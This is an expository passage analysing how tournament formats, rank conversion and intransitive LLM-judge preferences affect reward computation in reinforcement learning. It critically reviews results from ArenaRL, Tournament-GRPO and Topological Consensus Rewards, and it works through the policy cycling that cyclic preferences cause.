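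A knockout tournament among eight responses produces one champion, one losing finalist, two losing semi-finalists and four first-round losers, so half the group ties for last after a single match. Even a perfect judge would not break these ties. With a perfect judge and a random draw, the second-best response has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and tying with the worst. It has a three in seven chance of being in the same half of the draw as the best, which prevents it from reaching the final.

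In the ordered table, a random knockout gives C and D the same number of wins 32% of the time and puts B above A 37% of the time. A round robin takes twice as many matches and reduces these figures to 23% and 27%. It is therefore clearly better at ranking the group, though no better at picking A as the winner.

Organisers can also let eliminated players play on for the lower places. Sziklai and colleagues did this in their simulated knockouts, so that every player had five matches and the tournament produced a full ranking. For eight responses, this format takes 12 matches, as many as a three-round Swiss tournament. But a response that loses its first match can finish no higher than fifth, even if it wins the next two, while one that wins its first match and loses the next two finishes fourth. The Swiss system ranks a response with two wins above a response with one, whatever the order of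 the wins. Sziklai and colleagues similarly suggest that the Swiss system is accurate because it doesn't eliminate a player after one loss and it uses the history of results.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments for both purposes. Its method, RM-NLHF, trains a judge to write critiques that make the same main points as human critics, because judges often pick the right response for a bad reason. In one test, a model wrote eight answers to each problem and the judge ran a tournament to choose which one to submit, so only the champion mattered. On HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, this raised the model's score from 77.1% to 86.0%. Using a judge trained only to give the right verdicts instead lowered the score from 77.1% to 75.0%.

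To train a policy, they needed a score for every response, so they used double elimination from ArenaRL to convert verdicts into scores. After 100 steps, the policy trained with their judge won 52.3% of its matches against a policy trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39.4%. Both policies used the same format, so the result is evidence about the judges, not double elimination. The judge's advantage may not be general. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of judge on other models and used them to train policies. The policies had similar scores, with 19.7 and 19.2 on creative writing, and 40.4 and 40.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

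### ArenaRL's comparison of formats

ArenaRL trains agents that search the web or look up maps, trains and flights before they answer. Its judge, Qwen3-Max, reads the reasoning, tool calls and final answers of both responses in a match, then scores each response.

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of ranking a group of eight:

- **Anchor only.** The policy writes one greedy response, called the anchor, and seven sampled ones. The judge compares each sampled response with the anchor, and the scores determine the ranking.
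- **Seeded knockout.** The anchor ranking supplies the seeds for a knockout. Responses rank by how far they get, and average scores separate those that go out in the same round.
- **Double elimination.** The draw is random, which keeps the number of comparisons close to that of the seeded knockout.
- **Swiss system.** There are three rounds, with Buchholz scores as the tie-break.
- **Round robin.** Responses rank by win rate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as the gold standard.

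They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,600 examples of travel planning, then trained it with each format. The test had 250 queries, 50 for each of five tasks. Two judges compared each answer with a reference answer from a strong commercial model, and the win rates below exclude ties. The last column averages the four tasks other than place search.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate | Place search | Other four tasks |
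|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no tournament | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin with much less computation, and they use it for the rest of their experiments. But the experiment measured how well the trained models performed, not how accurate the advantages were, and the differences between formats come entirely from one task. On the other four tasks, all five formats are within 1.4 points, and the seeded knockout scores lowest.

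The choice of test queries alone gives each mean win rate a standard error of up to three points. The gap of 0.4 between the seeded knockout and the round robin is therefore too small to show which is better, and the gap of 5.1 between the best and worst formats is not much larger than chance could produce. The differences in place search are too large to come from the choice of queries, but they could come from differences between training runs, if some runs happened to learn to use the search tool well and others did not. Zhang and colleagues report only one result per format, so their results can't rule this out. Every format gained more than 11 points over the fine-tuned model, so training with any of these tournaments helped.

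The design also doesn't separate the effect of format from that of seeding, because the knockout was seeded, double elimination was not, and the experiment included neither an unseeded knockout nor a seeded double elimination. In the ordered table, double elimination with a random draw picks A as the winner more often than a perfectly seeded knockout does. ArenaRL's seeds are far from perfect, because each rests on one comparison with the anchor.

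Seeding has another drawback when the results become rewards. A response that gets a lucky score against the anchor meets a weaker opponent in the first round. In the ordered table, B wins its first-round match 70% of the time against D but only 40% of the time against A. Sports organizers accept this advantage as a reward for past performance, but in training it lets one noisy comparison influence the next result.

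Group size made more difference than format. With the seeded knockout, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. Larger groups, however, require the policy to write more responses. With groups of 16, ArenaRL far outperformed GRPO with single scores, which stayed at 16.4%, the same as the fine-tuned model. The GRPO judge read only the final answers, which may explain some of that lead.

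### Repeated knockouts

Yang and colleagues' Tournament-GRPO runs several knockouts on the same group and adds up each response's points. Before each round, it shuffles the remaining responses and pairs them off. Each win earns one point. With eight responses, a knockout needs seven judge calls and the champion earns three points. After M knockouts, the method rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, adds a point for correct formatting, and standardises the rewards as GRPO normally does.

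A single knockout always gives totals of 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If all eight responses have the right format, the champion's advantage is +2.02, the other finalist's is +1.07, the losing semi-finalists get +0.12 and the four first-round losers get –0.83. Repeating the knockout with new draws separates responses that would tie after a single one.

The average total does not converge to a win rate, however, because a response plays a second match only if it wins the first, and its next opponent has also won. In the ordered table, the expected points per knockout are 1.17 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.38 for D. The win rates are evenly spaced, but the expected points differ by 0.32 between A and B and only 0.22 between C and D. After standardisation, the difference from win rates is small. A's advantage is +1.43 instead of +1.34, and B's is +0.34 instead of +0.45.

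Two knockouts can rank the same group very differently, as one example from Yang and colleagues' training shows. Eight responses proposed a method for studying sanitation in South African low-cost housing, and the highest total after two knockouts was 3 points out of a possible 6. A champion earns 3 points in the knockout it wins, so each champion must have lost its first match in the other knockout. If the judge tossed a coin for every match, both champions would do so in 29% of groups. The top response still received the full reward of 1.

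Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge compares four responses at once and picks two to advance. Each knockout takes three judge calls and stops when two responses remain. They trained models with each version and with different numbers of knockouts, then scored them on a benchmark of research reports after one and two passes through the data.

| Knockouts per group | Pairs, one pass | Pairs, two passes | Fours, one pass | Fours, two passes |
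|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the effect of the format depends on the stage of training. In their view, pairs give a sharper signal early on, when some responses are clearly bad, and fours work better later, when the responses are closer in quality. Chance is a simpler explanation. Adding knockouts makes the totals less noisy and hardly changes what they measure, so there is no obvious reason why three should be worse than both two and four. Each setting had only one training run, and much of the spread in the ten results (a standard deviation of 3.9 points after one pass and 3.1 after two) is probably variation between runs.

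Yang and colleagues' headline comparison is between their best tournament after one pass, which scored 52.3, and a round robin, which scored 46.3. But the best of ten results with a standard deviation of 3.9 would typically be about six points above their average even if all ten settings were equally good. The average tournament scored 47.1 after one pass and 51.8 after two, about one point above the round robin both times.

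The evidence for knockouts was stronger when a second judge, Qwen3-30B, graded models from the first pass. Models trained with one to four knockouts that compared four responses at once scored between 38.6 and 43.1, ahead of the round robin at 35.5 and every method based on single scores. This suggests that the gains are not just a closer fit to the training judge. However, the effect of the number of knockouts differed between the two judges. Under the first, the model trained with three knockouts scored about six points below the one trained with a single knockout, while under the second they scored almost equally, at 38.7 and 38.6. Yang and colleagues repeated this evaluation three times and found differences of at most about 0.1 points, but grading the same models again cannot show how much a new training run would differ. On a benchmark of professional health questions, the pair-based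 tournaments scored from 51.1 to 52.5 and the round robin scored 51.7.

Knockouts shortened training somewhat, from 88.6 hours with a round robin to 67.8 hours with three knockouts per group. The number of judge calls explains only part of the difference in training time. Four knockouts use 28 calls, the same as a round robin, but training with them took 73.1 hours. Single scores use about as many calls as one knockout, but training took 11.5 hours with scores and 59.7 hours with the knockout.

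### Turning ranks into rewards

Whatever the format, ArenaRL converts each response's place into a reward:

reward = 1 – rank / (N – 1)

The best response has rank 0. With eight responses, the standardised advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22.

When responses are nearly equal, standardising their scores amplifies noise because it divides by a tiny standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues present ranking as a solution, and it does remove the tiny divisor. The standard deviation of eight evenly spaced rewards is always 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies every advantage by 3.06, which changing the learning rate could also do. Ranking also limits the effect of outliers. One stray score in a group of eight can produce a standardised advantage of 2.65, while a rank can produce no more than 1.53.

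But ranking amplifies small differences before the division. Eight equally good responses still receive eight different ranks, so their advantages are as large as those of eight responses that differ greatly. Standardised scores have the same property, since their average squared advantage is also 1 in every group. Ranks therefore improve on scores only if the judge orders responses more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them.

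When eight equally good responses play a round robin, the standard deviation of their win rates falls from 0.19 with one verdict per pair to 0.06 with nine independent verdicts, and it approaches zero as more are added. The advantages shrink too, as long as the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. But the spread of the ranks stays the same however many matches the judge decides. If the algorithm sorts responses with equal win rates into separate places, neighbouring places still differ by 0.44 in advantage. Giving tied responses the average of their places would avoid this.

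None of these experiments tests the conversion to ranks. ArenaRL turns even its round-robin win rates into ranks, so its results do not show whether using the win rates directly would have worked better.

The spread of win rates in a round robin can also show when a group's results are mostly noise, because it is close to 0.19 for coin-toss verdicts and 0.33 for a perfect ranking. A trainer could skip groups close to the lower figure or reduce their advantages. A single knockout does not allow this check, because it always produces one response with three wins, one with two, two with one and four with none, however noisy the verdicts are. A three-round Swiss tournament of eight also has a fixed set of totals. If the knockout is repeated, a trainer can check whether the same responses keep winning.

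## Intransitive preferences and how to tell them from noise

Every tournament format assumes that the responses in a group can be ranked. The cyclic table has no ranking because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, so extra matches would not reveal a best response. But a judge whose win probabilities follow a clear order can produce the same three results by getting one verdict wrong. A trainer would want to discard that mistake, whereas a real cycle is part of what the judge prefers.

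### Three grades of transitivity

Say that i *beats* j if p(i,j) is above ½, and assume that no two different responses are exactly even. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C. Three conditions, each stricter than the one before, restrict what can then happen between A and C:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that A beats C.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C).
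- The *Bradley-Terry condition* requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C.

Each row of this table describes three responses.

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | weak | strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | yes | no | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | yes | yes | yes |

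The top row is the cyclic table. The row below it is the earlier example of L, M and N. It has a clear order but fails the strong condition, because the best response beats the worst less often than the middle one beats the worst. In the row with 0.95, the best response beats the worst too often to fit Bradley-Terry strengths. The ordered table belongs in the same class, though it only narrowly fails the Bradley-Terry condition.

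### When the field cannot change the order

In the example of L, M and N, changing the mix of opponents reversed the order of two win rates. Strong stochastic transitivity holds if and only if no such change can reverse the order of any two responses' win rates.

To prove the "if" direction, suppose that no field reverses an order, that A beats B and that B beats C. A's win rate against a field made up only of B is p(A,B), which is above ½, while B's is ½. No other field can therefore put A behind B, so a field made up only of C gives p(A,C) ≥ p(B,C). Similarly, B is ahead of C against a field made up only of C, so it cannot be behind C against a field made up only of A. This gives p(B,A) ≥ p(C,A), which means that p(A,C) ≥ p(A,B). Together, the two lower bounds on p(A,C) are the strong condition.

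For the "only if" direction, suppose that the strong condition holds and that i beats j. Take any other opponent k.

- If j beats k, the condition applies to i, j and k in that order and gives p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k).
- If i beats k and k beats j, then p(i,k) is above ½ and p(j,k) is below it.
- If k beats both, the condition applies to k, i and j in that order. It gives p(k,j) ≥ p(k,i), which again means that p(i,k) ≥ p(j,k).

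When k is i or j, one of the two probabilities is ½ and the inequality follows from p(i,j) > ½. So i does at least as well as j against every opponent, and therefore against every mixture of opponents.

A trainer therefore doesn't need Bradley-Terry strengths to keep the order of responses stable. The field changes at every step as the policy changes, but under the strong condition the order of any two responses by expected win rate never reverses. The weak condition doesn't guarantee this. A single shared reference is a field with one member, so if a judge's true win rates rank responses differently against two references, the strong condition must fail, even if the judge's preferences contain no cycle.

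### Where cycles come from

A judge that weighs several criteria can produce cycles. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X is better than Y on intelligence and money, Y is better than Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X on looks and money. A person who always picks the partner that is better on two of the three criteria will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, all in this direction. Random slips should have produced some cycles in the opposite direction too.

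The same arithmetic works with judges in place of criteria, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 1780s. Suppose one judge ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If a trainer asks one of the three at random for each comparison, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The cycle comes from pooling the judges, since each judge's own preferences are transitive.

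The log-odds around this loop add up to about 2.1 instead of zero, so no scalar reward can fit the pooled verdicts. Dong and colleagues, who use the same example, also found that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A model that represents two responses identically has to treat them as equal, which loses information but also hides any cycle that includes them. On joke ratings and sushi rankings, finer representations lost less information but left more disagreement that no scalar reward could fit, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

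Cycles can also arise when a judge ignores small differences. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested this in 1969 with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in probability was plain between the first and last gambles, and many people chose the likelier one, so their preferences formed a cycle. A judge that prefers the livelier of two stories unless one is clearly less coherent could produce the same kind of cycle.

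Researchers still dispute how much human intransitivity is real. Tversky had each participant choose 20 times from each pair and looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the proportions. He picked his eight participants from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to the effect. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation for only one of the eight.

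Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person whose ranking changes from one moment to the next is like Condorcet's pool of judges, and can violate weak stochastic transitivity while holding a perfectly transitive ranking at every moment. They proposed a different test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of rankings

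p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

Condorcet's example reaches this limit. The cyclic table has a sum of 2.7, so no mixture of rankings could produce it. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's results and those of more than 20 other studies, and concluded that many were consistent with transitive preferences. Michael Birnbaum replied that their analysis treats repeated choices as independent, and that proportions can mislead when the choices are not independent. May's result is harder to reconcile with transitive preferences, because his students' combined choices have a sum of 2.08 and all the cycles run in the same direction. However, each student chose only once between each pair.

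### Splitting a table into ratings and cycles

A preference table can be partly ordered and partly cyclic, and it helps to measure how much of each it contains. The formula used earlier for a shared reference already separates the two. With W as the win rate against a field in which every response is equally common, it becomes

p(i,j) – ½ = (W(i) – W(j)) + c(i,j)

The difference in win rates is the *rating part*, and the remainder c is the *cyclic part*. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. Their win rates are 0.567, 0.500 and 0.433.

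| Match | p – ½ | rating part | cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.300 | +0.067 | +0.233 |
| B against C | +0.300 | +0.067 | +0.233 |
| C against A | +0.100 | –0.133 | +0.233 |

The cyclic part has the same value at every step of the loop. The squared entries of the two parts add up to the same total as the squared original entries, so each part has a well-defined share of that total, and the cyclic part's share here is 86%. The cyclic part averages to zero over each response's opponents. All-play-all win rates therefore keep the rating part and drop the cyclic part, while a single shared reference leaves the cyclic part in the rewards as opponent luck.

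This split is a simple case of the *Hodge decomposition*, which mathematicians developed for flows. Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues turned it into a ranking method, HodgeRank, in 2011. When some pairs have never met, the decomposition has a third part, for inconsistencies around longer loops that can't be detected from any set of three matches. David Balduzzi and colleagues applied the idea to game-playing programs in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), adding a cyclic term to Elo ratings so that they could predict results in games like rock-paper-scissors.

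Balduzzi and colleagues split the log-odds instead of the probabilities. This matters because the cyclic part of the log-odds is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry condition holds. In the table with probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.95, every match has a cyclic part of 0.71, even though A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, which is not a cycle. A large cyclic part therefore shows that ratings fit badly. Whether there is a cycle depends only on which win probabilities are above one half.

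### How often model judges produce cycles

A judge that picks each winner at random provides a baseline for measured cycle rates. Three matches among three responses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so this judge produces a cycle in 25% of triples. With four responses, there are six matches and 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of these correspond to a ranking, and the other 40, or 62.5%, contain a cycle. A group of four that contains a cycle has one or two cyclic triples out of four, so rates per triple and rates per group are not comparable.

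In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers by 20 language models to prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. They averaged the probability the judge assigned to each verdict over both orders of presentation. With GPT-4-Turbo, the share of cyclic triples rose from 4.0% when the three models differed clearly in quality to 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share stayed between 20.9% and 22.9% however close the models were, which is close to what coin-tossing would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo also changed at least one of its three verdicts on over 96% of prompts when the order of the answers changed.

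In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared two ways of getting a verdict from the same judge. One takes the most likely verdict in each order of presentation and combines the two, giving a tie if they conflict. The other averages the judge's probabilities across the two orders before choosing a verdict. For Xu and colleagues' judges, the ranges below cover different sets of models. For the other judges, they cover judging with and without written reasoning.

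| Judge | Reading | Intransitive triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | averaged probabilities | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | averaged probabilities | 4.0–8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | single verdicts | 21.8–23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | averaged probabilities | 2.3–4.0% |
| GPT-4o | single verdicts | 2.2–2.6% |
| GPT-4o | averaged probabilities | 0.3–0.7% |

Averaging the probabilities removed most of the intransitivity, partly because Wang and colleagues also count a triple as intransitive if A beats B and both tie with C, and averaged probabilities almost never tie. Written reasoning made both of their judges slightly more intransitive, and Xu and colleagues found the same for GPT-4-Turbo, even though reasoning reduced its position bias.

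Definitions can change the figures far more than this. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, a strong commercial model. It treats a verdict that flips with presentation order as a tie, draws each tie as an arrow in both directions, and counts every response that sits on a loop of arrows. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three responses count. The figure mostly reflects how ties and upsets link many responses together, and gives little information about how often three clear verdicts form a cycle.

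Cycles on single prompts largely disappear when results are averaged over a benchmark. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo, but the ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline. When each model in turn was the baseline for ranking the others, only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking. Between any two rankings, 61% of models kept their place on average.

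A failure of the strong condition would produce this pattern, in which an order exists but win rates against a fixed opponent do not reliably reveal it. Some of the changes must also come from sampling error, since several of the models were nearly equal. When Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to a full round robin, the resulting ranking agreed better with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website than the ranking from the fixed baseline did. The rank correlations were 96.4% and 95.0%, both after correction for length.

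A training group has no such averaging, because its responses all answer one prompt. They also come from one policy and tend to be close in quality, the condition under which GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu and colleagues propose finding cycles in each training group and removing them before computing rewards. They first measured how often groups of four responses from RewardBench 2 contained a cycle. Among current judges, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rate depends partly on how readily a judge declares a tie, because a tie breaks a cycle. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 6.7% with a prompt that asked for clear winners and 2.3% with one that told the judge to declare a tie whenever in doubt.

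Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has the judge compare all pairs and draws an arrow from each winner to the loser. It then builds a ranking step by step:

1. Any response with no losses among those still unplaced goes to the front, and any with no wins goes to the back.
2. If neither kind exists, the response with the best balance of wins over losses goes to the front.
3. Once every response has a place, the method deletes all verdicts that contradict the ranking.
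4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses in the verdicts that remain, standardised within the group.

The aim is to delete as few verdicts as possible. Finding the minimum is computationally hard for large groups, but this approximation takes less than a millisecond for eight responses.

The argument for deleting verdicts is that a serious mistake contradicts many other verdicts. If the judge wrongly prefers the worst response to the best, that verdict forms a cycle with every response in between. A correct verdict forms a cycle only if other verdicts are wrong. In simulations with groups of 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, while errors made up 20% of all verdicts.

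Smaller groups give the method less information. Suppose four responses have the true order A, B, C, D and exactly one of the six verdicts is wrong. If the mistake is between neighbours, such as B over A, the results still form a perfect ranking and the error can't be detected. Judges make this kind of mistake most often, because neighbours are the closest in quality. If the mistake is between responses two places apart, such as C over A, the results contain a cycle of three, and any of its verdicts could be the wrong one. The wrong verdict can be identified only when it places D over A.

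Deletion can also add noise when a cycle is symmetrical. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the win rates are equal and every advantage is zero. TCR has to delete one of the three verdicts, and nothing in the results favours one choice over another. If it deletes C's win over A, the advantages become +1.22 for A, 0 for B and –1.22 for C.

### The training results

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user requests with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which few studies of tournament rewards have done. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five runs.

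| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 7.95 ± 0.02 |
| separate scores | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 8.12 ± 0.08 |
| win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 8.44 ± 0.04 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 8.32 ± 0.04 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 | – | – |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |

TCR scored highest on all three. It led win rates by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, with a standard error of about 0.7. In a further comparison, it led by 0.8 to 1.7 points with each of four judge prompts, so the advantage is probably real. With a smaller model and another training algorithm, the lead on Arena-Hard was 0.6 points and WritingBench showed no gain (8.37 against 8.39).

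It is much less clear that removing cycles is the reason. TCR deletes nothing from a group without cycles. Wins minus losses also give the same standardised advantages as win rates if a tie counts as half a win. If training groups had cycles about as often as the test groups of four, the two methods would differ in fewer than one group in ten.

Comparing TCR with HodgeRank isolates the effect of deletion. As Liu and colleagues define it, HodgeRank chooses ratings whose differences are as close as possible to the judge's verdicts, coded as +1, 0 and –1. When every pair of responses has been compared, each response's rating is its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. After standardisation, this is TCR without the deletion step. TCR's lead over HodgeRank is 0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so there is no sign that deletion helped. The rest of the gap between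 TCR and win rates must come from the treatment of ties or from chance.

The gap on MT-Bench is too large to be due to chance. But separate scores, which cannot form cycles, also did much better there than win rates, so something other than cycles may have hurt the win-rate model's performance.

Liu and colleagues also tried deleting a random verdict from each cycle, which scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard, and reversing one, which scored 51.0. They take the weak result for reversal as confirmation that cycles come from uncertainty rather than from consistently reversed beliefs. But the score for reversal is only 0.6 points below that for plain win rates, about one standard error.

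### Whether cycles are mostly random error

TCR assumes that cycles are mostly random error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences over several criteria can be truly cyclic, and that TCR would then delete valid verdicts. Their simulations cannot test this assumption, because they generate every cycle by adding random errors to a true ranking.

The observed rate of cycles also doesn't show whether they come from noise or from intransitive preferences. Rates of 5 to 9% are far below the 62.5% that coin-tossing would give, so the verdicts are clearly not pure noise. But if each verdict on a group of four is wrong with a small probability q, independently of the others, a cycle appears in roughly 3q of groups, since three of the six possible single errors create one. A q of about 2.3% would therefore produce the rate of 6.7%. A judge that never makes a random error but has truly cyclic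 preferences in 6.7% of groups would produce the same rate.

The same judge and prompt picked the labelled winner in 85.7% of comparisons and missed it in 14.3%. Some of these misses may be ties, which made up about 8% of verdicts, but the judge still picked the wrong winner in well over 2.3% of comparisons. Most of its errors are therefore either consistent errors or random errors on close pairs that rarely show up as cycles, and TCR can't correct either kind.

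Results from other judges are mixed. When a judge answers without written reasoning, the probability it assigns to a verdict is how often it would give that verdict if asked repeatedly, so averaged probabilities exclude sampling noise. By this measure, GPT-4o had hardly any cycles, which supports the premise for that judge. GPT-4-Turbo still had cycles in 4.0 to 8.5% of triples, and Xu and colleagues found some even among prompts where all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders. Random sampling and position bias cannot easily explain these cycles, though the counts do not show whether the preferences were strong or barely above one half.

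A direct test would judge the same cycles again. Once a first round of verdicts has turned up a set of cycles, the trainer sets those verdicts aside, since they were selected for being cyclic, and has the judge decide the three matches of each cycle once more in random order of presentation. Some triples will form a cycle again, and the direction of the new cycle is informative. The chances of the two directions are

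p(A,B) · p(B,C) · p(C,A) and p(B,A) · p(C,B) · p(A,C)

If the judge compares the three pairs in a cycle again, the results may form the same cycle or its reverse. The log of the ratio of these two probabilities is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, which is zero if Bradley-Terry strengths exist. So if cycles are only noise around such strengths, the original and reverse cycles should appear equally often in repeat judgments, even when the responses differ in quality. In the cyclic table, 72.9% of repeats would produce the original cycle and 0.1% the reverse. The test needs only three judge calls per cycle, and the trainer can pool the results over a thousand cycles from different prompts.

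An imbalance between the two directions of a cycle would rule out noise around Bradley-Terry strengths, but it would not prove that the preferences are cyclic. If response A beats B with probability 0.60, B beats C with probability 0.60, and A beats C with probability 0.95, cycles in one direction are about eight times as common as cycles in the other, although the responses have a clear order. Establishing a cycle requires separate evidence for each of its three preferences. Suppose the judge decides each match 20 times, as Tversky's participants did, and a cycle counts as real only if all three expected winners win at least 14 times. A cycle with win probabilities of 0.8 would pass 76% of the time, while three even matches would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. The non-cyclic case most likely to pass has two certain matches and one even match, and it would pass 6% of the time.

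For a cycle that passes, the sum of the three win probabilities hints at its source. A judge that merely switches between rankings, for instance by stressing plot in one reading and style in the next, cannot produce a sum clearly above 2. A sum below 2 neither rules out such switching nor establishes it.

The repeats must also vary something besides the random seed. A judge that always outputs its most likely verdict will repeat an arbitrary choice 20 times out of 20, so a cycle built from such choices will look stable. Changing the order of the responses and the wording of the instructions would show whether the preference depends on the responses or on how the prompt presents them.

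## What training does with cyclic preferences

If repeated matches confirm that a cycle is real, a trainer can still leave it in the reward. The cyclic table, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9, is small enough to work out what happens next. For a policy that writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the on-policy win rates are

W(A) = 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.54

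W(B) = 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.38

W(C) = 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.58

C gains most because it beats the response the policy writes most often. But as C becomes common, B's win rate rises, and once B is common, A's win rate rises too.

### Why the policy goes in circles

| Policy (A / B / C) | W(A) | W(B) | W(C) | gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.58 | C |
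| 30% / 20% / 50% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.54 | B |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.38 | A |

With very small steps, the policy passes through these three mixtures and then returns to the first. Theorists usually study an update that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · W), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C, the responses' advantages are 0.4(b – c), 0.4(c – a) and 0.4(a – b), which always add up to zero. In a very small step, the logarithm of each probability changes in proportion to the response's advantage, so the sum of the three logarithms stays the same. The product a · b · c therefore stays at its starting value of 0.03. The policy can't reach an even mixture, where the product would be 0.037, or drop a response, which would make the product zero. Instead it keeps going round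 a loop on which each probability swings between about 18% and 52%.

Each finite step lowers the product unless the three win rates are equal, because the average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average. The loop therefore widens. Near the even mixture, a learning rate of 0.1 gives laps of about 270 steps, each ending roughly 7% further from that mixture than it began. At a learning rate of 1, a lap takes 28 steps and doubles the distance. Eventually the policy writes almost nothing but one response for a long stretch, then switches to the response that beats it. An ordinary policy gradient circles in the same direction at a different pace.

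This can look like steady progress. In the table, the second row's mixture beats the first row's, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each 52.8% of the time. No fixed score can rise at every step of such a run, because it would have to be higher when the policy returned to its starting point than when it left.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds the same behaviour in pipelines that repeatedly collect comparisons and retrain. With cyclic preferences, a pipeline that always uses its latest model as the reference is unstable regardless of its other settings. A pipeline can settle if the developer anchors it more firmly to a fixed reference model, samples fewer of the compared responses from the current policy, or makes the policy respond less sharply to preferences.

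### The minimax winner

Since no single response is best here, the natural target is the minimax winner, a policy π* with V(π*, μ) ≥ ½ for every policy μ. A policy meets this condition if no single response has a win rate above ½ against it, because a mixture of responses can't do better than its best member.

This condition has only one solution in the cyclic table. W(A) ≤ ½ requires b ≤ c, W(B) ≤ ½ requires c ≤ a, and W(C) ≤ ½ requires a ≤ b, so all three probabilities must be one third.

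John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that any table with a finite number of responses has at least one minimax winner. If one response beats all the others, the minimax winner produces only that response. Two players who both use a minimax winner are at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing policy alone.

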